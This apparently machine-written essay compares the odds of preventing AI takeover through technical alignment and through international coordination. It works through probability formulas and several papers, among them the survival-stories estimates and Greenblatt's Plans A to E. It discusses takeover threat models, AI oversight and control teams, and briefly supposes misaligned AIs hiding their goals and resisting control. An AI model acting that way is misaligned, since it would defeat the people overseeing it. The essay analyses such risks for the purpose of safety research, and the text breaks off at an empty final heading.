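# What a fair comparison of the odds of AI alignment and international coordination requires

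## The two routes and the arithmetic of comparing them

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Many people who worry about it fear a takeover, in which misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended) gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Most proposals for preventing a takeover follow one of two routes. The alignment route relies on technical work to make very capable AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The coordination route relies on an agreement among states or companies to slow, limit or halt the development of dangerous AI.

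The odds of success for each route are not enough to decide where money and talent should go, because they measure different things and leave out how the routes affect each other. People often rank the routes by these odds anyway. Someone who gives alignment a 30% chance and a treaty a 10% chance, for example, concludes that money and talent should go to alignment. That conclusion may be right, but it does not follow from the two numbers.

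### Grace's complaint

The suspicion that people judge the two routes by different standards predates most numerical estimates of their odds. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2022) caricatures a conversation that Grace had heard around her for years. In it, some people propose to design a godlike, perfectly good AI before anyone builds a ruinous one. When told that this sounds extremely ambitious, they answer that it is very important and that they are very smart. They give up after fifteen years. When someone then suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI instead, they dismiss the idea as delusional because it would require coordinating a great many people.

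Grace said her strongest view was that nobody should apply "such different standards of ambition" to the two kinds of work. She argued that alignment researchers meet enormous technical obstacles with enthusiasm, while people treat obstacles to a slowdown as reasons to stop thinking about one. She called the second response a "can't do attitude". She suggested that if Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, had taken the same attitude towards technical work, he would have noticed the obstacles to alignment in 2005 and given up.

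Grace was complaining about how people reason, and did not claim that a slowdown is more likely to succeed than alignment. Her first guess on whether anyone should attempt any particular slowdown was "probably", but she had no strong view and warned that she knew only one part of a large community. Her category was also broad, covering a general fall in AI funding, a shift of researchers towards less risky work, and a halt to some kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. A fall in funding requires no agreement, so it is not part of the coordination route. Two people can therefore give "slowing down AI" very different odds without disagreeing, if one is thinking of a world treaty and the other of a few laboratories losing their investors.

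The sceptics Grace was answering had a serious argument. If careful developers slow down, careless ones get there first, and an agreement to prevent this would have to bind governments that distrust each other. Grace replied with a small game. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, and a player who builds loses one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything, a loss of ten units each. If the world survives and only one player has built, that player takes ten units from the other. Each player does best by matching the other. If the rival builds, building has an expected payoff of −6 and abstaining −10. If the rival abstains, building has an expected payoff of −1 and abstaining 0.

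Grace said that she had made up the parameters. If the chance of destruction is low enough, the game turns back into an ordinary arms race, in which building is always the better choice. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith uses different numbers to describe a similar game. He likens it to a stag hunt, in which each player's best choice is to cooperate if the other does too. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes the essay in a personal capacity, adds that a player who does not believe in the danger will race whatever the others do, and that a player who assumes the others will defect may cause them to. This second problem makes treaties harder to forecast, because a widely believed forecast of failure can itself lower the chance of success. Pessimism about alignment can drive away funding and talent, but it cannot change whether a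 given training method works.

In April 2026, Grace asked in *An easy coordination problem?* what exactly prevents Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei from agreeing to pause and winning over China's leader. All four run leading AI companies and call the risk huge. One forum reply was that most of them hold borrowed power, which may last only as long as their AI progress does. Another reader expected no pause and had put their remaining hope in alignment.

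### What "50% fine" covers

Grace doesn't put a probability on either route in either essay. Other people may learn little from a stated probability anyway, as an exchange on LessWrong shows. The exchange was in the comments on paulfchristiano (2019), *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a post about training methods by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Ofer had argued that AI built under safety restrictions would lag behind AI built without them, so technical work would probably need help from governance. Wei Dai, another regular of the forum, mentioned having collected several published estimates of AI risk, all of which looked too optimistic.

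Ofer answered that the published figures looked like marginal probabilities, which average over every way the future could go, including futures in which governments step in and save the situation. An optimistic marginal probability is weak evidence that the world can manage without governance, since the optimism may partly depend on governance succeeding. Ofer proposed collecting conditional probabilities instead, in this case the probability that safe and competitive AI arrives given that no one intervenes politically.

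Christiano then gave roughly this kind of number, about 50% that "we'd be fine without any kind of coordination". Wei Dai welcomed it and asked what it meant. Did it cover every threat to human existence, only AI risk, or only the failure of alignment in a narrow sense? Did it include the chance that AI speeds up other dangerous technologies? Was coordination supposed to be absent until AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks) arrives, or until the end of the universe? Did "fine" mean that humanity survives, or that it achieves a nearly optimal universe? Wei Dai admitted to having produced nothing clearer, and Christiano did not answer in the thread.

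These questions matter because one person could consistently give 50% for surviving the arrival of AGI without a takeover and 15% for a nearly optimal long-run future, and a listener who hears only "fine" cannot tell which outcome is meant. The phrase "any kind of coordination" is just as loose. Read strictly, it rules out domestic regulation and even an informal understanding between two companies, which describes a stranger world than the present one. Read as "no international treaty", it describes something close to the default. Carlsmith also points out the case of "burning a lead", in which a developer ahead of its rivals uses its advantage to work on safety. That slows development without anyone else's consent, and it is unclear whether Christiano's 50% allows for it.

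Earlier in the same thread, Ofer gave a better-specified estimate. It assumed that OpenAI, with $10 million a year and an otherwise unchanging world, would need X years to build AGI by any means available. Ofer then estimated how long OpenAI would need to build an aligned AGI by iterated amplification, the method Christiano favoured, in which a model learns to imitate the better judgments it reaches by consulting itself many times. Ofer gave a 5% chance that this would take at most 2X years, 30% for at most 10X and 60% for at most 100X. The budget is tiny by current standards and the numbers are one commenter's guesses, but the estimate is specific enough that a critic can say which part looks wrong and why. It also shows that the two routes are connected, because an aligned system that takes ten times as long to build will come too late unless something holds the other builders back.

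### Four combinations

Probability theory has a standard way of keeping such matters apart. Let A stand for the success of alignment, and C for an agreement that comes into force and holds. Each either happens or does not, which makes four combinations, and the world ends up in exactly one of them. The chance of a good outcome is then a sum of four terms:

```
P(good) =  P(A and C)          × P(good | A and C)
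        +  P(A and not C)      × P(good | A and not C)
        +  P(not A and C)      × P(good | not A and C)
        +  P(not A and not C)  × P(good | not A and not C)
```

The vertical bar means "given". In each line, the left factor is the chance that the combination occurs, and the right factor is the chance that things go well if it does.

If alignment succeeds and an agreement holds, developers have both working methods and time to apply them. The chance of a good outcome should then be high, though perhaps short of certainty. Carlsmith's main worry about international restraint is that many versions of it would concentrate power over AI in a few hands, which could cause harm even if the world avoids an AI takeover.

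If alignment research produces working methods but there is no international agreement, developers still have to choose to use them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, list conditions under which alignment techniques fail, starting with a low willingness or ability to bear the "safety tax", the loss of performance or money that safety may require. A developer in a close race has a strong reason to avoid that tax.

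If an agreement holds while alignment remains unsolved, safety depends on nobody building the dangerous systems, and the value of the term depends heavily on how long the agreement lasts. Waiting also leaves more time for other catastrophes. Carlsmith assumes, for illustration, a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, and argues that a delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the danger from AI faster than these other risks accumulate.

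The last line covers the case where both routes fail. A good outcome then requires luck, such as superintelligence proving much harder to build than expected. Pessimists put the probability of a good outcome in this case near zero. Others put it higher, and people who seem to be arguing about treaties sometimes actually disagree about this probability.

The formula holds whatever anyone believes about AI, so it favours neither route. It requires seven estimates, three for the left-hand factors, since all four must add up to one, and four for the right-hand factors. A single overall probability doesn't determine these seven numbers. Christiano's 50%, for example, combines the two lines without an agreement, and the same figure could come from confidence in alignment research or from a belief that unaligned systems would turn out mostly harmless.

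### When failures come together

Many people estimate the chance that both routes succeed by multiplying their separate chances. For example, a 30% chance of alignment and a 30% chance of an agreement would give a 9% chance of both. This is valid only if the two are independent, meaning that news about one wouldn't change the odds of the other. Failures are correlated when the routes fail together more or less often than they would if they were independent.

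Suppose each route fails with probability 0.7. If the failures are independent, both routes fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Now suppose the failures have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means independence and 1 means the routes always succeed or fail together. This correlation adds 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.105 to both the chance that both routes fail and the chance that both succeed. It subtracts 0.105 from the chance of each of the two cases where only one route fails.

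| Combination | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes succeed | 9% | 19.5% |
| Only alignment succeeds | 21% | 10.5% |
| Only coordination succeeds | 21% | 10.5% |
| Both routes fail | 49% | 59.5% |
| **Safe if either route suffices** | **51%** | **40.5%** |
| **Safe if safety needs both** | **9%** | **19.5%** |

Each route has a 30% chance of success in both columns. If either route is enough on its own, the correlation lowers the chance of safety by more than ten percentage points, because the second route tends to fail when the first does. The correlation more than doubles the chance of safety if both routes are needed, because they also tend to succeed together. At a correlation of 1, the chance of safety is 30% in both cases.

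Engineers know this reversal well. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), on software built from several AI agents, proves that when failures tend to occur together, multiplying the components' separate reliabilities understates the safety of a system that needs every component and overstates the safety of one that relies on spares. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time. Accounting for a measured correlation between the failures lowers the chance that at least one step fails from 9.75% to about 8.3% and raises the chance that both fail from 0.25% to about 1.7%. The same arithmetic applies to alignment and coordination, although software errors are not evidence about diplomacy.

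Dung and Mai apply the spare-component case to alignment. If ten safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1, and any one of them is enough, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion when their failures are independent. When the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 0.1, the same as for a single technique. Dung and Mai tentatively find that many of the techniques they examined share ways of failing. They do not discuss treaties, but at least one item on their list, extreme or sudden growth in AI capability, could plausibly cause both negotiations and alignment research to fail. That would make it a common cause, meaning a single condition that raises the chance of failure on both routes.

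So whether correlation is good or bad news depends on whether the routes are substitutes, either of which is enough, or complements, which work only together. Grace's 2022 essay left this open by calling slowing down an "alternative or complementary" response. A permanent ban that nobody could evade would be a substitute for alignment, and alignment would be a substitute for a treaty if it turned out to be easy and cheap. In his case for restraint, Carlsmith mostly treats the two as complements, because safety research takes time and restraint provides it. He rejects the advice to give up technical work and campaign only for restraint.

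The formula also covers intermediate views. The effect of correlation depends on the chance of a good outcome when both routes succeed, plus the chance when both fail, minus the chances in the two mixed cases. Positive correlation lowers the overall chance of a good outcome if the result is negative and raises it if the result is positive. For example, someone might put the chance of a good outcome at 90% when both succeed, 60% with alignment alone, 50% with an agreement alone and 10% with neither. The result is −0.1, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers the overall chance only from about 36% to 35%, so this person has little reason to argue over how strongly the failures are correlated.

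### Means and ends

The 10% chance of a treaty is the chance that governments sign it. A takeover could still follow if a signatory cheats, a country outside the treaty builds the system, or the treaty lapses before anyone has made AI safe. The 30% chance of alignment, as people ordinarily use the phrase, is the chance that powerful systems exist and do what their developers and users intend. Because a treaty is a means and alignment in this sense is an end, ranking the two figures doesn't show which route is more likely to succeed.

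To make the treaty's 10% comparable, one has to multiply it by the chance of a good outcome given a treaty. If that chance is 80%, the treaty route adds eight percentage points to the overall chance of a good outcome, and if it is 30%, the route adds three. Carlsmith treats the objection that international restraint is unlikely separately from the objection that it would not work, but he notes that the two are linked, since governments that expect a regime to fail are less likely to set it up.

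Even after this conversion, the figures overlap. Suppose alignment succeeds 60% of the time with a treaty, because of the extra years, and about 27% of the time without one. If the chance of a treaty is 10%, the overall chance of alignment is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.267, or 30%. A fifth of that 30% comes from worlds that also have a treaty, so adding the two routes' figures would count those worlds twice. Dependence is the change in one route's odds because the other has succeeded or failed. Its size varies with the wording of the treaty. For example, a ban on all advanced AI work might also stop the research that, on Carlsmith's account, is the main reason to want the extra time.

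Alignment can also be stated as a means. "Researchers find a method that works" is a weaker claim than "everyone who builds a dangerous system uses it", and a person who gives 30% to the weaker claim has left out the safety tax, which could deter some builders from using the method. The remedy for both routes is to name one end, such as no takeover by 2050, and estimate its chance with and without each means.

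A fair comparison therefore has four requirements. It must judge both routes by the same definition of success, which specifies an outcome and a date. It must give a value to partial success, such as a pause that lasts three years or alignment methods that work only for weaker systems. It must state how correlated the two routes' failures are, and how much each route's odds depend on what happens to the other. These last two are separate because very fast AI progress could make both routes fail without either failure causing the other.

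The people most likely to supply the estimates also have a stake in them. If Grace is right, people who have spent years on alignment judge its obstacles leniently and those of other approaches harshly. Campaigners for a pause may well do the opposite. Ofer suggested in the 2019 thread that respectable organisations may be unwilling to publish very pessimistic estimates, so even a careful collection of public figures could be skewed towards optimism.

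## The survival stories paper: a ban and alignment as separate ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), includes both a ban on dangerous AI and success at alignment in a single calculation of humanity's chances of survival. It begins with a two-premise argument for doom. The first premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, meaning capable of threatening humanity's survival, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject at least one premise, and the paper sorts the ways of doing so into four "survival stories".

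In two of the four stories, extremely powerful AI never arrives, either because the science proves too hard (a "technical plateau") or because humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"). In the other two, it arrives but humanity survives. In the alignment story, the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. In the oversight story, some systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

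The ban is a demanding version of the coordination route because it has to last for thousands of years. The alignment story requires less than the alignment route, since AI systems only need to be indifferent enough to leave humanity alone, perhaps because they care only about obscure mathematics. Oversight is also technical work, so comparing the paper's figures for a ban and for alignment alone leaves out part of what safety researchers do.

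### Why each story might fail

AI progress might not plateau, because AI systems may come to improve other AI systems at an accelerating pace. Even if it plateaued before superintelligence, millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy could threaten humanity. Cappelen and colleagues mention the view that current methods will run short of training data or never produce systems that can plan, but they think such obstacles matter more over decades than over millennia.

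A ban needs decision-makers who believe in the danger. The paper's evidence that they don't is an April 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic said "We don't have clear and present danger." Governments and companies that did believe in it would still want the profits and power AI offers, and they would face the race problem in Grace's game. Stopping also gets harder as economies come to depend on AI. The terms of a ban would be hard to set too, because a ban on anything beyond today's systems would have a fuzzy boundary, and a ban on all machine learning would give up far more.

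Cappelen and colleagues think one of the more plausible ways to get a ban is a warning shot, a harmful but survivable AI accident that changes what people believe or are willing to do. Small accidents are likely but change few minds, and accidents big enough to change many are rarer. For a ban to follow, an AI system must also clearly have caused the accident, and engineers must not be able to prevent a repeat with a small fix. The precedents are mixed. Cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal. The Hindenburg disaster did end the development of airships, but no successful precedent has held back a technology for a thousand years.

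In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) find serious ethical and practical problems with relying on accidents, and suggest that unrest over lost jobs could lead to an international ban instead. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this in their reply to critics, because labour unrest has usually delayed automation without ending it, and unrest among American workers does little to change Chinese policy.

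Alignment has different problems. Companies want AI workers that advance one firm's interests against another's, which puts the systems in conflict with some people from the start. Almost any goal takes energy and computing power that people also want, and even a system with a harmless goal may resist human control. If a laboratory built a system that was indifferent to people and left Earth without harming anyone, it would go back to work on one it could use. Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that training on human ratings, the most prominent alignment method they consider, will work for much more powerful systems.

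One critic objected that states also have conflicting goals and rarely destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues replied that deterrence requires rivals of comparable strength, and that over thousands of years states might well cause a catastrophe of this size. They also said that their objections lower the probability of alignment but do not prove that it will fail.

The long time horizon weakens the case for oversight most. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks accumulate. For example, an independent risk of 0.1% each year would add up to about 63% over a thousand years. AI could help improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods in which new capabilities advance faster than the safeguards do. They also expect developers who have a safe system to be tempted to build a more powerful one.

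### From four guesses to a chance of doom

To estimate the chance of doom, Cappelen and colleagues imagine four biased coins, one for each survival story. Humanity tosses them in turn until one lands heads, which means survival, or all four have landed tails, which means doom. Each coin's chance of heads is therefore conditional on the earlier coins having landed tails. The figure for a ban is conditional on no scientific barrier having stopped AI, the figure for alignment on there being no ban either, and the figure for oversight on all three other stories having failed. The chance of doom is the product of the four chances of failure.

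The paper applies this to several invented characters. An "alignment fan", for example, gives the four stories chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, so the chances of failure are 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%:

```
P(doom) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216
```

| Chance that the story succeeds, given that those above it fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Pessimist | Alignment fan | Ban fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
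| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Ban | 90% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| **Doom** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **65.61%** | **21.6%** | **47.88%** |

These results are correct, but the surrounding text has some errors. A "hesitant pessimist", who gives each story a chance of between 5% and 25%, gets a chance of doom between 32% and 81%, not the paper's 24% to 81%. The paper also puts the strong optimist's chance of survival at 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that is the ratio between their chances of doom. Their chances of survival, 99.99% and 34.39%, differ by a factor of about three. The caption of the paper's table describes a product of the chances of success, although the calculation correctly multiplies the chances of failure.

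Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of doom is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75% to get below 5%. Cappelen and colleagues think the objections to each story make that much confidence hard to justify. But the four inputs are guesses, and the paper doesn't derive them from the objections.

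The table is less useful for choosing between the routes. The pessimist gives a ban and alignment the same 10% chance, yet the ban saves humanity in 9% of all cases and alignment in 8.1%. This difference arises only because the ban comes earlier in the sequence. A footnote in the paper describes a castaway whom either of two companies' boats could rescue. If both boats arrive and the castaway boards the first, the second would also have been enough. The calculation likewise counts toward the ban every case in which a ban holds, including those in which alignment would have worked without it.

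A better measure of a route is how much the danger grows without it. If the alignment fan gave a ban no chance, the probability of doom would rise from 21.6% to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 27%. If they gave alignment no chance, it would rise to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43.2%. The 27% assumes that alignment and oversight would work as often in the cases where a ban currently saves humanity as in the other cases, which can't be checked from the paper's four inputs. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in another footnote that people choosing a strategy may need the probability of doom given that strategy, which the table does not provide.

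### When the multiplication is valid

The multiplication is valid even if the failures are correlated, because each factor is conditional on the earlier failures. The result is wrong when people supply unconditional figures for stories that are not independent, as they may when asked "How likely is alignment to succeed?" Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to the stories "structurally independent" in their introduction, but later acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. For example, AI systems in conflict with people are hard both to align and to control.

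Suppose the moderate optimist's four figures of 50% are unconditional. If no scientific barrier slows AI down, negotiators have less time, so the chance of a ban might fall to 40%. If a ban fails too, developers are more likely to be racing and skimping on safety, so the chance of alignment might fall to 30%. Systems that turn out misaligned despite efforts to align them may be good at hiding it, so the chance that oversight works might fall to 20%.

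| Story | Chance taken alone | Chance after the earlier failures | Chance that every story so far has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ban | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Alignment | 50% | 30% | 21% |
| Oversight | 50% | 20% | 16.8% |

The chance of doom is now 16.8%, nearly three times the original 6.25%, even though the optimist gives each story the same overall chance as before. For example, a 50% chance of a ban can be the average of a 40% chance if the scientific barriers fail and a 60% chance if they hold.

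A failed ban can also be a good sign for alignment. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody pushes for a ban, and by 2040 a more powerful system gets past the old safeguards and destroys humanity. They use the scenario to argue that preventing accidents can have a hidden downside, but it also shows that a ban may fail because technical safeguards are working well. If a failed ban raised the optimist's chance of alignment to 60% and left the other figures at 50%, the chance of doom would fall to 5%.

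A temporary ban is harder to classify. Sterri and Skjelbred describe a ban as an enabler for two of the other survival strategies, presumably alignment and oversight, since both need time. But in the paper's calculation, a ban that lapses after thirty years has failed, and any alignment work done during those years counts towards alignment. Suppose a quarter of the cases without a permanent ban include a long pause, and alignment succeeds in 80% of those and 40% of the rest. Alignment then succeeds in 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 50%, of cases overall, the same as the alignment fan's figure. Two-fifths of that success comes from cases with a pause, but the calculation counts none of it towards coordination.

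### What counts as survival

Cappelen and colleagues count three outcomes as doom: extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Some takeovers would count as survival, so someone who wants to avoid any takeover would have to raise the paper's figure for doom. A disaster that killed millions of people would also count as survival if humanity recovered. They suggest that readers who care about disasters on that scale estimate "P(gloom)" instead.

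In a reply to the paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that the definition leaves out wellbeing. If AI systems competed with people for resources, humanity could survive in large numbers and keep its freedom but live so badly that the outcome would be as bad as extinction. Cappelen and colleagues accept the omission but doubt that including wellbeing would change the odds much, because competition fierce enough to reduce people to subsistence would probably leave them with too little to survive.

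Vredenburgh also questions whether a plateau ends the danger. AI systems of modest ability, spread through finance, government and the military, could gradually weaken those institutions until a shock brought them down, much as banks become vulnerable to a crisis when their cash reserves dwindle. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI able to cause extinction this way would not count as a technical plateau, because it would be powerful enough to destroy humanity over a long period. That keeps the definition consistent but makes a plateau harder to recognise. It also raises a problem for any ban that stops new systems but leaves existing ones in use.

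The definition also excludes partial success. A thirty-year pause counts as a failed ban, just as a failed negotiation does, even though many supporters of coordination would welcome a pause that long. The horizon of a few thousand years makes the paper's figures hard to compare with forecasts for 2050 or 2100.

### A calculation built from the other end

Leonard Dung argues that the survival stories method tends to overestimate the danger because it can miss ways to survive, such as a world in which many superhuman AI systems keep each other in check. Adding a category for "all other stories" does not help, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. The usual method, which lists the steps to doom, has the opposite weakness because it can miss ways to die. Dung therefore treats the survival method's estimate as an upper bound on the risk and the usual method's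 estimate as a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle that their estimate is an upper bound, but doubt that they have missed much.

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list steps to doom. The first version of their paper dates from March 2025. They use four probabilities:

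- p1 is the chance that transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a set period.
- p2 is the chance of an AI takeover if it arrives.
- p3 is the chance that the AI is misaligned if it takes over.
- p4 is the chance that an AI that takes over with good goals is non-corrigible, meaning that it does not correct its goals when they later prove harmful.

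Their "takeover" means that AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. It can therefore turn out well, unlike a takeover in the sense used elsewhere here. Doom follows if the AI is misaligned from the start, or if its goals are good at first but it is non-corrigible:

```
p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3  +  p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4
```

Growiec and Prettner try several sets of values. In the "Radically Agnostic" row, all four are 0.5. The two paths to doom then have chances of 0.125 and 0.0625, which add to 18.75%, or 19% in their table. In "Aligned ASI Possible" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), the values are 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6. Misalignment contributes 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.252, and failure to correct the goals contributes 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.2268. The total is 47.88%, or 48% in the table.

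By coincidence, this is exactly the ban fan's chance of doom in the survival stories paper, but the two totals come from very different estimates. The ban fan gives a ban a 30% chance and alignment a 20% chance, while "Aligned ASI Possible" puts initial alignment at 60% and has no figure for a ban. A ban could lower p1, but so could a scientific barrier or a shortage of money, and the model doesn't separate them. Growiec and Prettner consider whether a benevolent planner would choose to forgo transformative AI, but they don't estimate the chance that rival governments would agree to do so.

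Growiec and Prettner chose the values to roughly reproduce overall estimates that well-known people had already given. The two rows above correspond to Yoshua Bengio's 20% and Geoffrey Hinton's 50%, but they warn readers not to attribute the individual values to either researcher. To their knowledge, nobody has yet asked experts to estimate p1 to p4. More broadly, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, analyses of catastrophic AI risk usually express uncertainty through narrative or multiple scenarios rather than explicit probabilities, which makes them hard to use for setting priorities.

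## Greenblatt's five plans: takeover risk at each level of political will

The survival stories calculation counts a ten-year pause as a failed ban, while *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) treats it as a separate case. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts possible futures by political will, meaning how much governments and companies will give up to reduce the danger from misaligned AI. Each level of will makes a different plan feasible and allows a different amount of time for safety work. He describes five plans (the title leaves out Plan E), and his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

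### What each plan does with its time

Plan A needs strong international cooperation, which provides about ten extra years. Governments and companies invest heavily in safety during that time. The takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is slow and controlled. The 7% is the takeover risk that remains under these conditions.

In Plan B, the US government alone secures one to three years of lead time for focused safety work, without needing any rival state to agree. Plan B therefore need not involve the coordination route as defined here, although it takes far more political will than the plans below it.

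Under Plan C, the government does little, but the leading AI company is two to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses that lead to work on misalignment, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". People can't do the research themselves in a few months, so the company aims for a fast and possibly "janky" handoff to AI systems. *How do we more safely defer to AIs* defines such a handoff as letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. For it to go well, the AIs must not be scheming against people and must be aligned and competent enough for the job. The post recommends handing off to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires.

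One argument for handing off safety research to AI early assumes that the leading developer is only three months ahead of a rival. If making much more powerful AI safe would take people 25 to 125 years of research, that is 100 to 500 times longer than the lead allows, so only a very large and fast AI workforce could finish in time.

Under Plan D, the company's leaders give safety little support, and a small team inside the company gets a limited share of its computing power. The team extracts what safety research it can and prepares for a handoff that might plausibly be safe. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris had already described such a team in *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025). He argued that its measures have to use few resources and cause colleagues little trouble, or the company will reverse them. The team can gather evidence of danger, put basic safeguards in place and do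 alignment research, and outsiders can help by developing techniques that need few resources.

Plan E is what remains when hardly anyone is working on the problem. Greenblatt's advice for that case is to build political will.

### One total instead of two

Greenblatt's plans avoid the ranking error described at the start, where someone sets a 30% chance of alignment against a 10% chance of a treaty. An agreement has no success score of its own in his scheme. It is a condition under which alignment work goes better or worse, and the outcome is the same in every case: either AI takes over or it does not. The overall risk is an average over the plans, weighted by how likely each one is:

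```
P(takeover) = sum over the five plans of  P(plan) × P(takeover | plan)
```

This also assigns a value to partial success, since a two-year pause and a six-month lead each lower the risk by some amount.

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, by Shlegeris and Greenblatt, Greenblatt puts the overall chance of a misaligned takeover at about 35%. The table shows one way to arrive at roughly that figure. The risks for A and E are Greenblatt's. The risks for B, C and D and all the weights are illustrative. The risks for C and D fit his view that people are slightly more likely than not to avoid a takeover under D and clearly more likely than not under C.

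| Plan | Weight (illustrative) | Takeover risk | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: international cooperation | 5% | 7% | 0.35 points |
| B: US government secures a lead | 15% | 15% (illustrative) | 2.25 points |
| C: leading company spends its lead | 35% | 25% (illustrative) | 8.75 points |
| D: small team inside the company | 35% | 45% (illustrative) | 15.75 points |
| E: almost no effort | 10% | 75% | 7.5 points |
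| **Overall** | **100%** | | **34.6%** |

If ten percentage points of probability move from Plan D to Plan B, the overall risk falls by 0.10 × (45% − 15%), or three points, to 31.6%. If all of Plan D's weight moves to Plan B, the overall risk falls to 24.1%. Someone who disputes the original 34.6% estimate can change the weights if they disagree about the politics, or the risks under each plan if they disagree about the technical outlook.

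The three-point gain assumes that political will accounts for the whole difference in risk between the D and B rows. B's 15% is the average risk in worlds that reach Plan B, and those worlds may be unusual. Their governments may be more competent in general, which would help with much besides buying time. Or they may have acted because a warning shot showed that alignment was going badly, in which case the risk would be higher than the extra time alone suggests. A world that campaigners have pushed from D into B may resemble neither, so the 15% may not apply to it.

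The plans also differ in more than political will. Plan C requires a company that cares about misalignment and also happens to be ahead. A very cautious company with a rival two weeks behind has the will that Plan C assumes but almost none of the time, unless the rival slows down too. An understanding between the two companies would then matter a great deal, but the plans don't treat that as a separate case.

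### The case for working on C and D

Greenblatt concludes from the plans' likelihoods and risks that most effort should go to Plans C and D, and he stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. This is more a claim about which situation the world will probably end up in, and what people can still change there, than an endorsement of the alignment route over the coordination route.

Part of the argument is a political forecast. If strong international cooperation is unlikely, plans that depend on it will seldom be useful. Greenblatt's interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, opens with the complaint that safety researchers have thought too much about optimistic worlds, when the desperate ones are "where a lot of the risk lives". In the table, C and D together account for 24.5 of the 34.6 points, or 71%. However, an election or a serious accident could change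 the forecast's weights within months.

But a large share of the risk doesn't settle where effort should go, because people may be unable to do much about it. The argument also needs a premise about how far work can lower the risk within C and D. Suppose better techniques cut D's risk from 45% to 40%. With D at 35% of the weight, the overall risk falls by 1.75 points. Moving about six percentage points of probability from D to B would achieve the same reduction. The choice depends on whether a given budget is more likely to achieve the five-point cut or the six-point shift, and we can't determine that from the weights and risks alone.

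The remaining premise is about who can act. A researcher at an AI company can build a monitoring system this year but can't sign a treaty, while a diplomat is in the opposite position. Greenblatt published on the AI Alignment Forum, where many readers are in a position more like the researcher's, and his advice may suit them well. But a diplomat could accept all his numbers and still sensibly work on Plan A. The premise matters even among researchers. One commenter on Shlegeris's post argued that an extra safety-minded employee does more good at a company with very few of them than at Anthropic, where many people would try to put reasonable safeguards in place anyway.

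Work on Plans C and D also involves some persuasion. A company moves from D to C when its leaders decide to use their lead for safety. In the table, shifting ten points from D to C lowers the overall risk by two points. That decision takes the same general kind of political will as a treaty, but from a handful of executives instead of two governments.

Greenblatt still sees value in the more ambitious plans. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario built around a US–China deal. It is also called Plan A, but its other letters stand for somewhat different plans from Greenblatt's. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes Greenblatt as saying that the scenario's Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but is worth pushing for. One of his reasons is that it still helps if governments carry it out partially or badly.

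That reason strengthens the case for campaigning. Suppose a campaign for an international deal moves five percentage points of probability out of Plan D. One point goes to Plan A, and four go to Plan C because the debate has made one company more careful. The shift to A lowers the overall risk by 0.38 percentage points, and the shift to C lowers it by 0.8. About two-thirds of the benefit then comes from cases in which the campaign fails to get its deal, so judging the campaign only by the chance of a signed agreement would miss most of its value.

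### Can a small team do much?

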